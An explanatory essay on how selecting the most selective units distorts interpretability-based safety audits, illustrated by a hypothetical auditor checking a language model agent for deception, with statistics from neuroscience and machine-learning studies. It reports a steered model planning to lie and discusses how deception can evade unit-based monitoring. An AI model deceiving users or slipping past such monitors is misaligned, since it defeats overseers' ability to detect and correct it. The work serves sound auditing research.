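# Whether selecting the most interpretable units misleads safety conclusions about neural agents

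## Units, selectivity and the conclusions drawn from them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers that pass through it. Large networks have too many components to examine one at a time, so researchers often rank the components by how selectively they respond to something of interest (faces, plural nouns, talk of lying) and study the top ones. Neuroscientists studied brains this way long before anyone tried it on artificial networks. But the top-ranked components may be unlike the rest and may have little to do with the network's behaviour. This problem is most serious in safety research, which often draws conclusions about the goals of a *neural agent*, a network that chooses actions over time, such as a game-playing policy or a language model that uses tools.

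Suppose an auditor must report whether a language model agent is honest. The auditor collects transcripts, marks each one by whether the agent was deceiving the user, and correlates the activity of each of 100,000 units with these marks. The auditor then takes the ten units with the highest correlations, reads the passages that activate them most strongly, and gives them names such as "concealing a mistake". On a new set of transcripts all ten stay inactive, and the auditor reports that the agent is honest. The number of units is realistic. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated interpretation fails, gives a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 for one popular kind of unit, too many to inspect by hand. Real audits of frontier models also use labelled units.

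### What the auditor measures

A *unit* is a component whose activity on a given input can be measured as a single number, called its *activation*. The definition in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) covers single neurons, channels in an image-recognition network, and directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A neuron in a brain is also a unit.

*Selectivity* is how much more a unit responds to one class of input, or to one variable, than to others. The auditor's correlation is one of several measures of it. *Selection* means ranking units by such a score and reporting or studying only those at the top. The passages the auditor read are *top-activating examples*, the inputs on which a unit responds most strongly. Researchers commonly name units based on these examples.

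So far the auditor has only observed the network. A *probe* is also a tool for observation. It is a small classifier trained to predict a variable, here deception, from the network's activity, usually from many units. *Ablation* silences units to see what the network can no longer do. *Steering* raises or lowers a unit or direction while the network runs, to see how its output changes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) steered Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet by holding a unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they held a unit for secrecy at five times its maximum, the model planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

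### Superposition, and why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

It is often hard to say what a single neuron represents. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no property common to the three. Images optimised to activate the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts side by side. Neurons in large language models rarely seem to match a single clean feature, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

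The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network has more things to represent than neurons, so it represents each one as a direction across several neurons, and these directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, work through a small case with three colours and two neurons. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which spreads the three as far apart as a plane allows. For a colour with amounts r, g and b of each, the first neuron's activation is r − (g + b)/2 and the second's is (√3/2)(g − b). Neither neuron represents a single colour. The first rises with red and falls with green and blue, so anyone who named it from its top-activating examples would call it a red detector and miss its dependence on green and blue.

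Packing has a price. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce the activity (1/3, 0), so nothing later in the network can tell them apart. The confusion goes away if at most two of the colours are ever present together, though salmon and white then become impossible to represent. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, i.e. when few of them are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for suitably spread-out directions, d neurons are enough to recover which of n features are active, with high probability, so long as the expected number active is at most of the order of d/log n. (Neuroscientists have their own version of the puzzle in *mixed selectivity*, where one neuron's response depends on several variables at once.)

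A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity x from a few active parts out of a large stock:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the first network's activity, each f is a non-negative number giving how active that direction is on the current input, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the active parts, which pushes most of the f's to zero. Each direction with its f is an *SAE feature*, which researchers can rank and name like any other unit. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). They then had a second model describe 100 random features and 100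 random neurons, and tested how well the descriptions predicted activity on held-out text. By this test, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

SAEs have their own problems. *DECODE* points out that a feature can look clean in isolation even though it and a neighbour split one concept, such as mathematical vocabulary, arbitrarily between them. The reconstruction also omits part of the activity. Earlier comparisons with SAEs may also have underrated neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons did it almost perfectly, with the rest held at their average activity, and this set was as small as the one needed with SAE features. The earlier comparisons had measured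 activity after a layer mixes its neurons together, and measuring it before that step made the required set about 100 times smaller. However, Arora and colleagues chose their neurons by estimated effect on the output, and a ranking by selectivity might have picked others.

### Five conclusions from one ranking

The auditor's ten units could lead to any of these:

- *existence*: some unit tracks deception of the user;
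- *typicality*: most units are like these ten;
- *use*: the agent relies on these units when it deceives;
- *absence*: the agent has no representation of deception when these units are quiet;
- *goal*: the agent does, or does not, aim to deceive people.

Selection does no harm to an existence claim if the auditor checks it on data that played no part in the choice. Among 100,000 candidates some will correlate with the label by luck. Luck does not carry over to a second batch of transcripts, so a unit that keeps its correlation there does track the label, and it no longer matters how many candidates the auditor went through to find it. (Ten finalists give ten chances of a fluke, which calls for only a small correction.)

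The unit's label is less reliable than its correlation. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, read the top-activating sentences for neurons in BERT, an early language model. Neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs in a collection of Quora questions, to historical events (or perhaps just sentences that open with a date) in Wikipedia passages, and to people pulling things from pockets and briefcases in novels. The neurons they annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets, and random directions yielded patterns about as often as neurons did. The auditor's fresh data should therefore come from different users and tasks. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, rate a label based only on selected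 activating examples as weak evidence. Stronger evidence includes "hard negatives", inputs that resemble the named concept but aren't instances of it. For the auditor, these might be transcripts in which the agent accurately reports somebody else's lie or plays a swindler at the user's request.

Selecting the most interpretable units undermines claims about what is typical. The auditor's ten units are the most interpretable 0.01 per cent of 100,000, and a claim about most units needs a random sample. Templeton and colleagues used four hand-picked features to argue that interpretable features exist, but drew features at random to compare them with neurons. The same error can occur when interpreting a single unit, because its top-activating examples are also a selection. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced an automatic way to describe neurons in vision networks, examined the most interpretable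 neurons of their layers. It found that descriptions fitted the 0.1 per cent of images that activated a neuron most, but images from the top 1 and 5 per cent began to show quite different concepts. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) demonstrates a case in which examples from the middle of the activation range revealed a bias that the model had learned, but the strongest examples did not.

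A use claim concerns how a unit affects the rest of the network, while selectivity describes which inputs activate it. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten features most active on the prompt were among the ten whose ablation changed the answer most. The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California were both in the top five by ablation but ranked 70th and 97th by activity. This example illustrates the gap between selectivity and use but doesn't establish its size, because it measures activity on one prompt rather than selectivity across many, and the researchers call it somewhat cherry-picked.

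Interventions such as ablation give better evidence that a model uses a unit, but this evidence is also limited. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activity in a layer predicts refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may also produce refusals. In a pilot study, they reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence, though the count depends on how causally one reads verbs such as "encodes". Ablation can also miss a unit that the network uses because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a spare pathway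 may compensate for its loss.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a proper test of whether a network uses its selective neurons. They classify "if selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" as a weak hypothesis, because such neurons might exist even if the network did not need them. Their strong version predicts that silencing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on images with curves, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative prediction that if the network relies more on information spread across neurons, silencing a curve direction that involves many neurons should reduce accuracy more than silencing individual ones.

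Ranking units helps least when an auditor claims that something is absent, because the claim covers everything the auditor did not look at. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest SAE. The model plainly has information about the others, which may be in combinations of features or in features that a larger SAE would find. Similarly, an agent may be capable of deception even if the units the auditor checks stay quiet. The auditor's evidence is perhaps even weaker, since the agent could deceive in a way that none of the original transcripts contained.

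A claim about an agent's goals needs still more evidence. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals. The model might use that feature to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. Steering is not enough to establish a goal either, because a model that lies when someone forces a unit to five times its maximum may never lie on its own. The relevant evidence is how the agent acts across many situations, including ones where it would benefit from deceiving the user, and a correlation over a fixed set of transcripts provides little evidence about those. The conclusion that the agent is honest also has every weakness of the absence claim.

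### Two outlooks on clear units

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from units that are easy to interpret. Olah and colleagues treat them as the best starting point available, because understanding two neurons makes the connection between them readable. They compare the study of single features to the first microscopes, and report that thousands of hours studying individual neurons persuaded them that the typical neuron, or failing that some other direction in activation space, is understandable. Their strongest evidence concerns neurons that detect curves, and it goes well beyond top-activating examples. They tested these neurons on artificial curves at many angles, found that the next detector in the family responded as they rotated an image, and checked that later neurons use the output to detect circles and spirals. They also set the weights by hand and got much the same behaviour.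 *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) offers a narrower defence, that a neuron's tuning can reveal which algorithm the brain uses when biological constraints both limit the possible algorithms and shape individual neurons.

The opposing view is that clearly interpretable units are an unrepresentative minority. Neurons that respond to a single concept are only a small fraction of the population, according to *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025), and Leavitt and Morcos urge researchers to study properties that exist across neurons instead. Much of neuroscience has already moved in that direction. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the "neural population doctrine", which studies how the joint state of many neurons changes over time and treats each neuron as a partial view of that state. Information carried only by the joint activity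 is a *population code*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that research on vision networks moved on from single units in the same way, and that selectivity turned out to predict a unit's importance poorly.

Using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features does not settle whether selection misleads safety conclusions, because researchers still read the features one at a time, even though each is a pattern across many neurons. The answer depends on how much of a network's behaviour passes through the units that people can name. A researcher studying one mechanism can do good work even if little of the behaviour does, as long as the chosen units belong to that mechanism, but an auditor has to vouch for the whole agent, including the 99,990 units that nobody read.

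## How ranking units exaggerates what the top ones show

Even if no unit in the network had anything to do with deception, the auditor's ten top-ranked units would still show impressive correlations with it by chance. The size of those correlations depends on how many units the auditor searches and how many independent inputs are used to compute each correlation.

### Ranking units that track nothing

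Suppose a researcher measures how strongly each of 10,000 units correlates with a variable on 100 inputs, and no unit has any true relation to that variable. The correlations will still scatter around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1. The usual significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if no true relation exists. Researchers conventionally treat p below 0.05 as a finding, which with 100 inputs means any correlation stronger than about 0.20 in either direction. Five per cent of unrelated units will pass this test on average, so the researcher will report about 500 findings that are all false.

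Here the top-ranked unit typically has a correlation of about 0.39, because the most extreme of 10,000 draws from a bell curve typically lies about four standard deviations from the middle. That would be strong evidence (p below 0.0001) if someone had picked the unit in advance. But on 100 fresh inputs, the same unit's expected correlation is zero, and the measured correlation will usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2.

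Searching more units increases the exaggeration only slowly, with the top correlation rising to about 0.43 for 100,000 units. The number of inputs matters much more, since 1,000 independent inputs would lower the top correlation in the original list to about 0.13. For language models, the danger is therefore greatest where labelled examples are scarce. Transcripts of an agent really deceiving someone, for example, are much harder to obtain than ordinary text.

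The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and the chance of even one false positive among the 10,000 units is at most 5 per cent. A more lenient method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flukes among the units that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k/10,000, and accepts every unit up to that position. If 200 units pass, the cut-off is p = 0.001 and about 10 of the 200 may be flukes. That is fine for a list of candidates to examine further, but less so for a claim about one named unit, which could be among the 10.

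The best-known demonstration of what happens without a correction is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan, equivalent to units here) for a change in signal while the photographs were shown. At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise. No voxel survived either kind of correction, even when the researchers relaxed the permitted error rate to 0.25. Their target was published research that lacked a proper correction.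 Among the 2008 brain-imaging papers they checked for the journal version of the study, 193 of the 260 in *NeuroImage* used one.

### When the effects are real

Trained networks aren't pure noise, and the auditor can fairly reply that some units do track deception. Ranking exaggerates real effects too, though.

Suppose the units' true correlations follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and measurement on a limited number of inputs adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. The observed correlations then have variance τ² + σ², of which only τ² comes from real differences between units. So among all the units with a given observed correlation, the average true correlation is smaller by that same proportion:

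true estimate = observed × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. Let τ = 0.1, so that most units have weak but real correlations, and σ = 0.1, as with 100 inputs. The observed correlations then have a standard deviation of √0.02 ≈ 0.14, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.85 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.54. The shrinkage factor is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so the best estimate of that unit's true correlation is 0.27. In a random sample of units, positive and negative errors average out, but the units at the top of a ranking mostly have positive errors. The strongest true correlation among the 10,000 is about 0.39, and it usually belongs to a unit further down the ranking.

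This can make a safety measure look effective when it does nothing. Suppose the developers retrain the agent to be more honest, measure the top units again and find that their correlations with deception have fallen by half. In the example, the top unit's correlation would have fallen by half without retraining. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a similar mistake in neuroscience. A researcher sorts neurons by their activity before a treatment and finds that the quiet ones became more active afterwards and the active ones quieter, a pattern that noise alone can produce. Measuring the same units again in a copy of the agent that the developers did not retrain would show how much of the fall happens without retraining.

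The factor of one half depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 independent inputs, σ² drops to about 0.001 and the factor rises to 0.91. The formula also assumes the bell curve, so in a network where nearly all units are irrelevant and a handful correlate at 0.9, it would underrate those few. Ranking does little to exaggerate a very strong effect measured on plenty of independent data, and I think that's the best statistical case for studying single units.

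Strict thresholds also make a widespread effect look confined to a few specialized units. In the example with τ = 0.1, fewer than 20 of the 10,000 units would exceed Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.44, although about 450 have true correlations stronger than 0.2. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, made the same point about brain scans. Suppose neuroticism correlates at 0.3 with activity in half of the brain. A study of 20 people that tests every voxel at p < 0.001 will probably detect only a couple of small regions, with correlations averaging 0.75 to 0.80, so the link will look strong and highly selective. For an auditor, this false selectivity is perhaps worse than an inflated correlation, because it suggests that monitoring a few units is enough.

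### Double dipping

Corrections for multiple comparisons determine which units are selected, but they don't reduce the inflation in those units' correlations. Reporting these correlations as effect sizes is *double dipping*, which means using the same data to select units and to measure the strength of their effects.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed how easily this exaggeration can go unnoticed in a design that looks careful. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. From a region involved in recognising objects, they used all the scanning runs to pick the voxels that distinguished any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind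 of object and the judgement with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It was about as accurate when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

The split into training and test runs failed because the researchers had already used the test runs to help choose the voxels. When they chose voxels from independent data instead, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the judgement in the real scans. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent but stayed significant. The original analysis could not have shown that only one of the two apparent findings was real. Anyone who picks the 50 most selective units of a language model on a full dataset, and only then splits the data to train and test a probe, makes the same mistake.

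Double dipping can also bias a comparison other than the one used for selection. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that is equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by the difference between A and D, with a proper correction for multiple comparisons, and then tested A against B in the same data. The true difference between A and B is zero, but 20 of 100 simulations gave p < 0.05, because voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their measured response in condition A. An auditor would make the same mistake by choosing units that separate deception from small talk and then using the same transcripts to report that those units respond more to deception than to fiction about liars.

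These errors were common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, though they did not think that all 57 were wrong in their main claims. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) estimated that, because personality questionnaires and brain scans are both noisy, even a perfect underlying relation should show up as a correlation of no more than about 0.74. Many papers reported higher ones. Of the 53 research teams that answered a survey by Vul and colleagues, 28 had selected voxels for their correlation with a trait and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To show that this method can produce a high correlation between unrelated things, Vul and colleagues compared the temperature at a weather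 station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The average of the best-matching stocks had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

Yarkoni agrees that the correlations were inflated but disagrees about the cause. He considers a study of 20 people that tests ten brain regions at p < 0.005, where each region has a true correlation of 0.4. The researcher defines the regions in advance by anatomy, so there is no double dipping. But an observed correlation has to reach 0.6 to be significant, and in his simulations the significant ones averaged 0.69. He therefore blames small samples combined with strict thresholds. I don't think the two accounts are far apart, since reporting only significant results also selects on the data that supply the estimate. His example shows, though, that choosing the units in advance isn't enough to prevent inflation if the researcher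 then reports only those that reached significance.

More recent papers sometimes acknowledge this problem. Watanabe, Hirata and Suzuki (2026), in *Reversed functional gradient in primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in macaques that were learning which of several new objects earned a reward. They selected neurons whose response to the reward declined from the first correct choice to the eighth, as a surprise signal should. They then compared these neurons' responses to each of two surprising rewards (the first one, and free ones that came without warning) with their responses to each of two predictable ones (the eighth, and those in a familiar eye-movement task). They state in their methods section that comparing the first reward with the eighth "constitutes double-dipping", and that the other three comparisons are valid.

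That may be too generous. By the logic of the A-and-B simulation, neurons were more likely to enter the group if noise happened to raise their response to the first reward or lower their response to the eighth. This favours the expected result in any comparison that includes either reward. Only the comparison between free rewards and rewards in the eye-movement task includes neither. It was also significant, so the conclusion seems to hold, but it rests on one comparison free of this bias rather than three.

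### Why an agent's steps are not separate samples

Agents act over time, so it is easy to collect a lot of data from them and overestimate how much of it is independent. An agent that is close to a wall at one step of a game will probably be close to it at the next, and a language model that is lying at one token is usually still lying at the next. The activity of units can change slowly too. Two unrelated series that change slowly will often rise and fall together for a while, and a test that treats every step as a new sample will count this as strong evidence of a relationship. The salmon study did not correct for this either.

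*Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a series with itself one step later. Call it ρ₁ for the unit's activity and ρ₂ for the variable. If it fades geometrically (ρ after one step, ρ² after two and so on), the variance of the sample correlation between two unrelated series of n steps is approximately

(1/n) × [1 + 2ρ₁ρ₂ + 2(ρ₁ρ₂)² + …] = (1/n) × (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 − ρ₁ρ₂)

Independent samples would give 1/n. The n steps are therefore worth only

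n(1 − ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

independent samples, the *effective sample size*. Climate researchers, who work with slowly changing series all the time, use this formula when testing correlations, for example in *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall*.

With 1,000 steps and ρ = 0.95 in both series, the product is 0.9025 and the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 51. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of 0.14, but a researcher who counts 1,000 samples expects 0.03. That researcher will call any correlation above 0.06 significant, and about two thirds of unrelated units will pass. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 units raises the threshold to about 0.14, but around 30 per cent of unrelated units still exceed it, because the calculation still uses 1,000 samples, about 20 times the effective number.

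The loss depends on the product ρ₁ρ₂, so it disappears if either series has no autocorrelation. An experimenter who can set the variable at random at every step therefore keeps all 1,000 samples, however slowly the units change. This is possible for a variable such as the colour of an object in a game, but not for the agent's own deception, which persists over consecutive steps.

The formula is accurate only to the extent that autocorrelation fades geometrically with lag. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a more general version that uses the estimated autocorrelation at every lag. This version also assumes that the statistical properties of the series stay the same over time, but an agent's often change because its context fills up, or because it finishes exploring and begins to act on what it found.

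Counting tokens or steps as samples is also the mistake Makin and Orban de Xivry call inflating the units of analysis. In their example, a study of 10 people needs a correlation of 0.63 for significance, but if the researcher measures everyone twice and treats the results as 20 data points, 0.44 appears to be enough. Similarly, 50 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each are much closer to 50 samples than to 100,000 if each transcript is either honest or deceptive throughout.

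### Remedies and their limits

Measuring the chosen units on held-out data is the most dependable remedy for exaggeration, and it also protects an existence claim from luck. In the example with τ = σ = 0.1, the top unit's expected correlation on held-out inputs is 0.27, and the researcher doesn't need to know τ to measure it. For an agent, the researcher has to split the data by whole episodes, because splitting by random steps would put near-copies of the same moment on both sides. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend splitting by scanning run for the same reason. Holding data back makes the ranking noisier, but cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part, recovers much of the loss if the researcher chooses the units afresh in each round. Held-out data work only once, because if the auditor sees a disappointing result, picks other units and tries again, the test set has become part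 of the selection.

How different the new data must be depends on the claim. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010), several of the five researchers, who came from different sides of the debate, stressed that new runs from the same people don't support a conclusion about people in general. By analogy, an auditor vouching for one particular agent needs only new episodes from that agent, but a claim about language models as a class requires data from other models.

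A permutation test accounts for autocorrelation by comparing the real data with a null model, a set of data in which the claimed relation cannot be present. Shuffling individual time steps doesn't produce a suitable null model, because it destroys the slow changes that cause spurious correlations. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compared several methods on simulated drifting signals and found that the "pseudosession" method worked best. This method applies when the experimenter generated one of the two series at random. The researcher generates many more series the same way and checks whether the unit correlates better with the original series than with the new ones.

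If the variable is the agent's own behaviour, no such recipe exists, but the researcher can pair the activity from one episode with the labels from another. This preserves the autocorrelation in each series and breaks only the link between them. After each re-pairing, the researcher records the strongest correlation among all 10,000 units. Requiring the real top unit to beat 95 per cent of these records also corrects for the number of units searched. However, if every episode follows the same course, say with the deception always near the end, swapping labels between episodes changes very little, and the test can't distinguish a unit that tracks deception from one that tracks elapsed time.

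For claims about what is typical, the most important remedy is to report results for all the units, not just the top ones. This shows whether the top units stand apart from the rest or are simply the tail of a bell curve. Watanabe and colleagues recorded every neuron they came across, so they could report that surprise-like neurons made up 9.2 per cent of neurons in the posterior part of the region they studied and 6.0 per cent in the part at the very front of the brain, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Earlier studies had often analysed only neurons that passed a screening for strong responses, and had credited the front part with a leading role in such learning. In the full sample, areas further back had that role. A full distribution still contains noise, so it needs the same shrinkage as any single unit, and a list of 10,000 correlations does not measure combinations of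 units.

Fixing the criterion in advance prevents researchers from trying several scores and keeping the one that gives the nicest list. It doesn't by itself remove the exaggeration, because the top unit is still the highest scorer of 10,000. Researchers can also select units on something unrelated to the effect of interest, such as the sum of a unit's average responses to honest and deceptive transcripts, and then test the difference between those averages. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that even this fails when the conditions are unbalanced. Real audits will often have many more honest transcripts than deceptive ones. With 1,000 honest transcripts and 50 deceptive ones, for example, the deceptive average is much noisier, so a high sum favours units whose deceptive average is high by chance, which biases the difference towards deception.

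None of these methods can establish what a reliable correlation means. Makin and Orban de Xivry give the example of chocolate consumption, which correlates at 0.79 with the number of Nobel laureates across 22 countries, with a p-value below 0.001. That correlation may well be real, but it doesn't show that eating chocolate produces laureates. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" for a related error, in which researchers present something already known as a discovery because they never tested it against a model that includes the known facts. He estimates that this error has affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience in a decade. For the auditor, the known facts might include that the agent deceives mostly on difficult tasks. A unit that tracks difficulty will then correlate with deception in every new batch of such transcripts,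 under any threshold, and silencing it may not reduce the deception.

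## The same units under different measures of selectivity

More data makes a ranking depend less on chance, but the auditor still has to choose a measure of selectivity, and different measures can give the same unit very different scores. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, which studied AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded randomly chosen units in its last three hidden layers (conv5, fc6 and fc7). AlexNet is now outdated, but researchers still score units in much the same ways.

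### Four scores for one unit

Unit 1,199 in layer fc6 responds strongly to Monarch butterflies, which appear in 1,241 of the photographs. Its *precision* is the share of its 60 strongest images that belong to one category:

precision = (images of category A in the top 60) / 60

The butterfly unit scores 59/60, or 0.98. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of score in 2015 and counted any unit above 0.75 as an "object detector", though they had people judge what the top images had in common instead of using the network's categories. The score depends on only the top 60 images, so the unit could respond more weakly to the other 1,182 Monarchs, or not at all, and still get 0.98.

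*Class-conditional mean activity selectivity* (CCMAS) uses every image. It compares the unit's average response to category A with its average response to everything else:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest)

The butterfly unit's CCMAS is 0.92, which means that its average response to Monarchs is 24 times its average response to other images. But CCMAS doesn't measure how the responses are spread. A unit that is silent on every photograph except one picture of a Monarch has a CCMAS of 1 for Monarchs, the highest possible. Many of AlexNet's hidden units are silent on a large share of images, so μ_rest is often tiny, and even a weak average response to one category can give a high score. One unit in fc7 scored 0.81 for maypoles and almost the same for chainsaws. Another had the highest CCMAS of any hidden unit, 0.94, yet only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most came from the category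 it scored highest for. A unit can also have perfect precision and a CCMAS near zero, if it responds strongly to everything and very slightly more to one category.

*Recall at perfect precision* is the share of a category that outranks every image from every other category:

recall at perfect precision = (images of A ranked above every other image) / (all images of A)

A unit with a score of 1 separates its category from the rest completely. One of the butterfly unit's top 60 images isn't a Monarch, so at most 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs can rank above that image, and the score is below 0.05. This measure is harsh because a single image from outside the category determines the score. However, Gale and colleagues found much the same pattern when they allowed 5 per cent error.

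*Informedness* treats the unit as a yes-or-no test with a threshold:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of a category's images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images below it. Each unit's score uses the category and threshold that give the highest value. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. The butterfly unit scores 0.82, which seems high, but the formula does not account for how rare the category is.

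The measures give conflicting results for many other units too. Of the 2,239 units sampled from fc7, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The best recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 0.08, for another Monarch unit, whose precision was 0.97. Across units, precision and CCMAS correlated at 0.38, and informedness correlated at 0.15 or less with each of the other measures. Two researchers who used different measures to pick the "most selective" units of AlexNet could therefore end up with quite different lists.

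### Why a good score can mean mostly false alarms

Monarchs make up about one in 580 of the photographs. Suppose a threshold catches 90 per cent of them and 8 per cent of everything else, which gives an informedness of 0.82. With r for the first share, f for the second and b for the proportion of Monarchs (the *base rate*), the share of images above the threshold that really are Monarchs is

r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

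About 1,100 Monarchs are above the threshold, along with about 57,600 other images, so roughly 98 per cent of the images that pass are false alarms. For the real unit, Gale and colleagues report a figure above 99 per cent (their other numbers imply slightly less), and they found at least 96 per cent for every unit they examined. They call this the false-alarm rate, but that term usually means f, the share of other images that pass, which is only 8 per cent in the example. Raising the threshold so that only the top 60 images pass removes nearly all the false alarms but loses 95 per cent of the Monarchs.

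If half of the test images were Monarchs, 92 per cent of the images above the same unit's threshold would be Monarchs. A deception unit with the same r and f would also score 92 per cent if an auditor tested it on equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts. But if one real transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, only about one in 90 of the unit's alarms will be right. The unit may still be useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but an alarm on its own would be weak evidence that the agent had lied.

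One fair objection to these results is that Gale and colleagues compared each unit with AlexNet's 1,000 output categories, and a unit that detects Monarchs poorly could still be excellent at detecting a wing pattern that many Monarchs share. They acknowledge this, suggesting that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs, and they admit that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. Their evidence refutes the label "Monarch detector" but leaves open whether the unit has some other clear meaning.

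For safety, the more worrying result may be that the unit did not respond at all to 72 of the Monarch photographs. The researchers had kept only images that AlexNet classified correctly, so the network recognised all 72. Anyone who watched only this unit would have concluded that those photographs contained no butterfly.

The researchers also checked 49 units in two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. An earlier method had labelled these units bus detectors because the image regions that activated them overlapped with the pixels showing buses. The test set had 100,000 photographs, 300 of them of buses. For the best of the 49 units, 58 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly showed buses. For most of the units, fewer than 20 did. A random 100 photographs would include fewer than one of a bus on average, so many of these units do respond to buses, or to something that often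 comes with them, but they also respond to a great deal else.

### What people saw in the units

For each unit, Gale and colleagues then generated 100 pictures that activated it strongly and asked five or six volunteers whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said they did for 4.3 per cent of the units in conv5 and 3.1 per cent of those in fc6. Even then, the object they named matched the category of the photograph that most activated the unit only about a third of the time in conv5 and a quarter of the time in fc6. An earlier version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, reports that the hidden units with interpretable pictures were not the highly selective ones.

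These percentages probably understate how many units people can interpret. The volunteers had to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, though a hidden unit could plausibly respond to any of these. Each unit in the output layer stands for a known category, but the volunteers recognised an object for 59 per cent of them and so missed about two in five. Correcting the hidden-layer percentages by the same factor still leaves them below 8 per cent.

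### Labels describe the strongest responses

The butterfly unit responds at least weakly to about 125,000 photographs, and its top 60 are 0.05 per cent of those. A label based on the top 60 can be accurate about those photographs and still describe the unit poorly.

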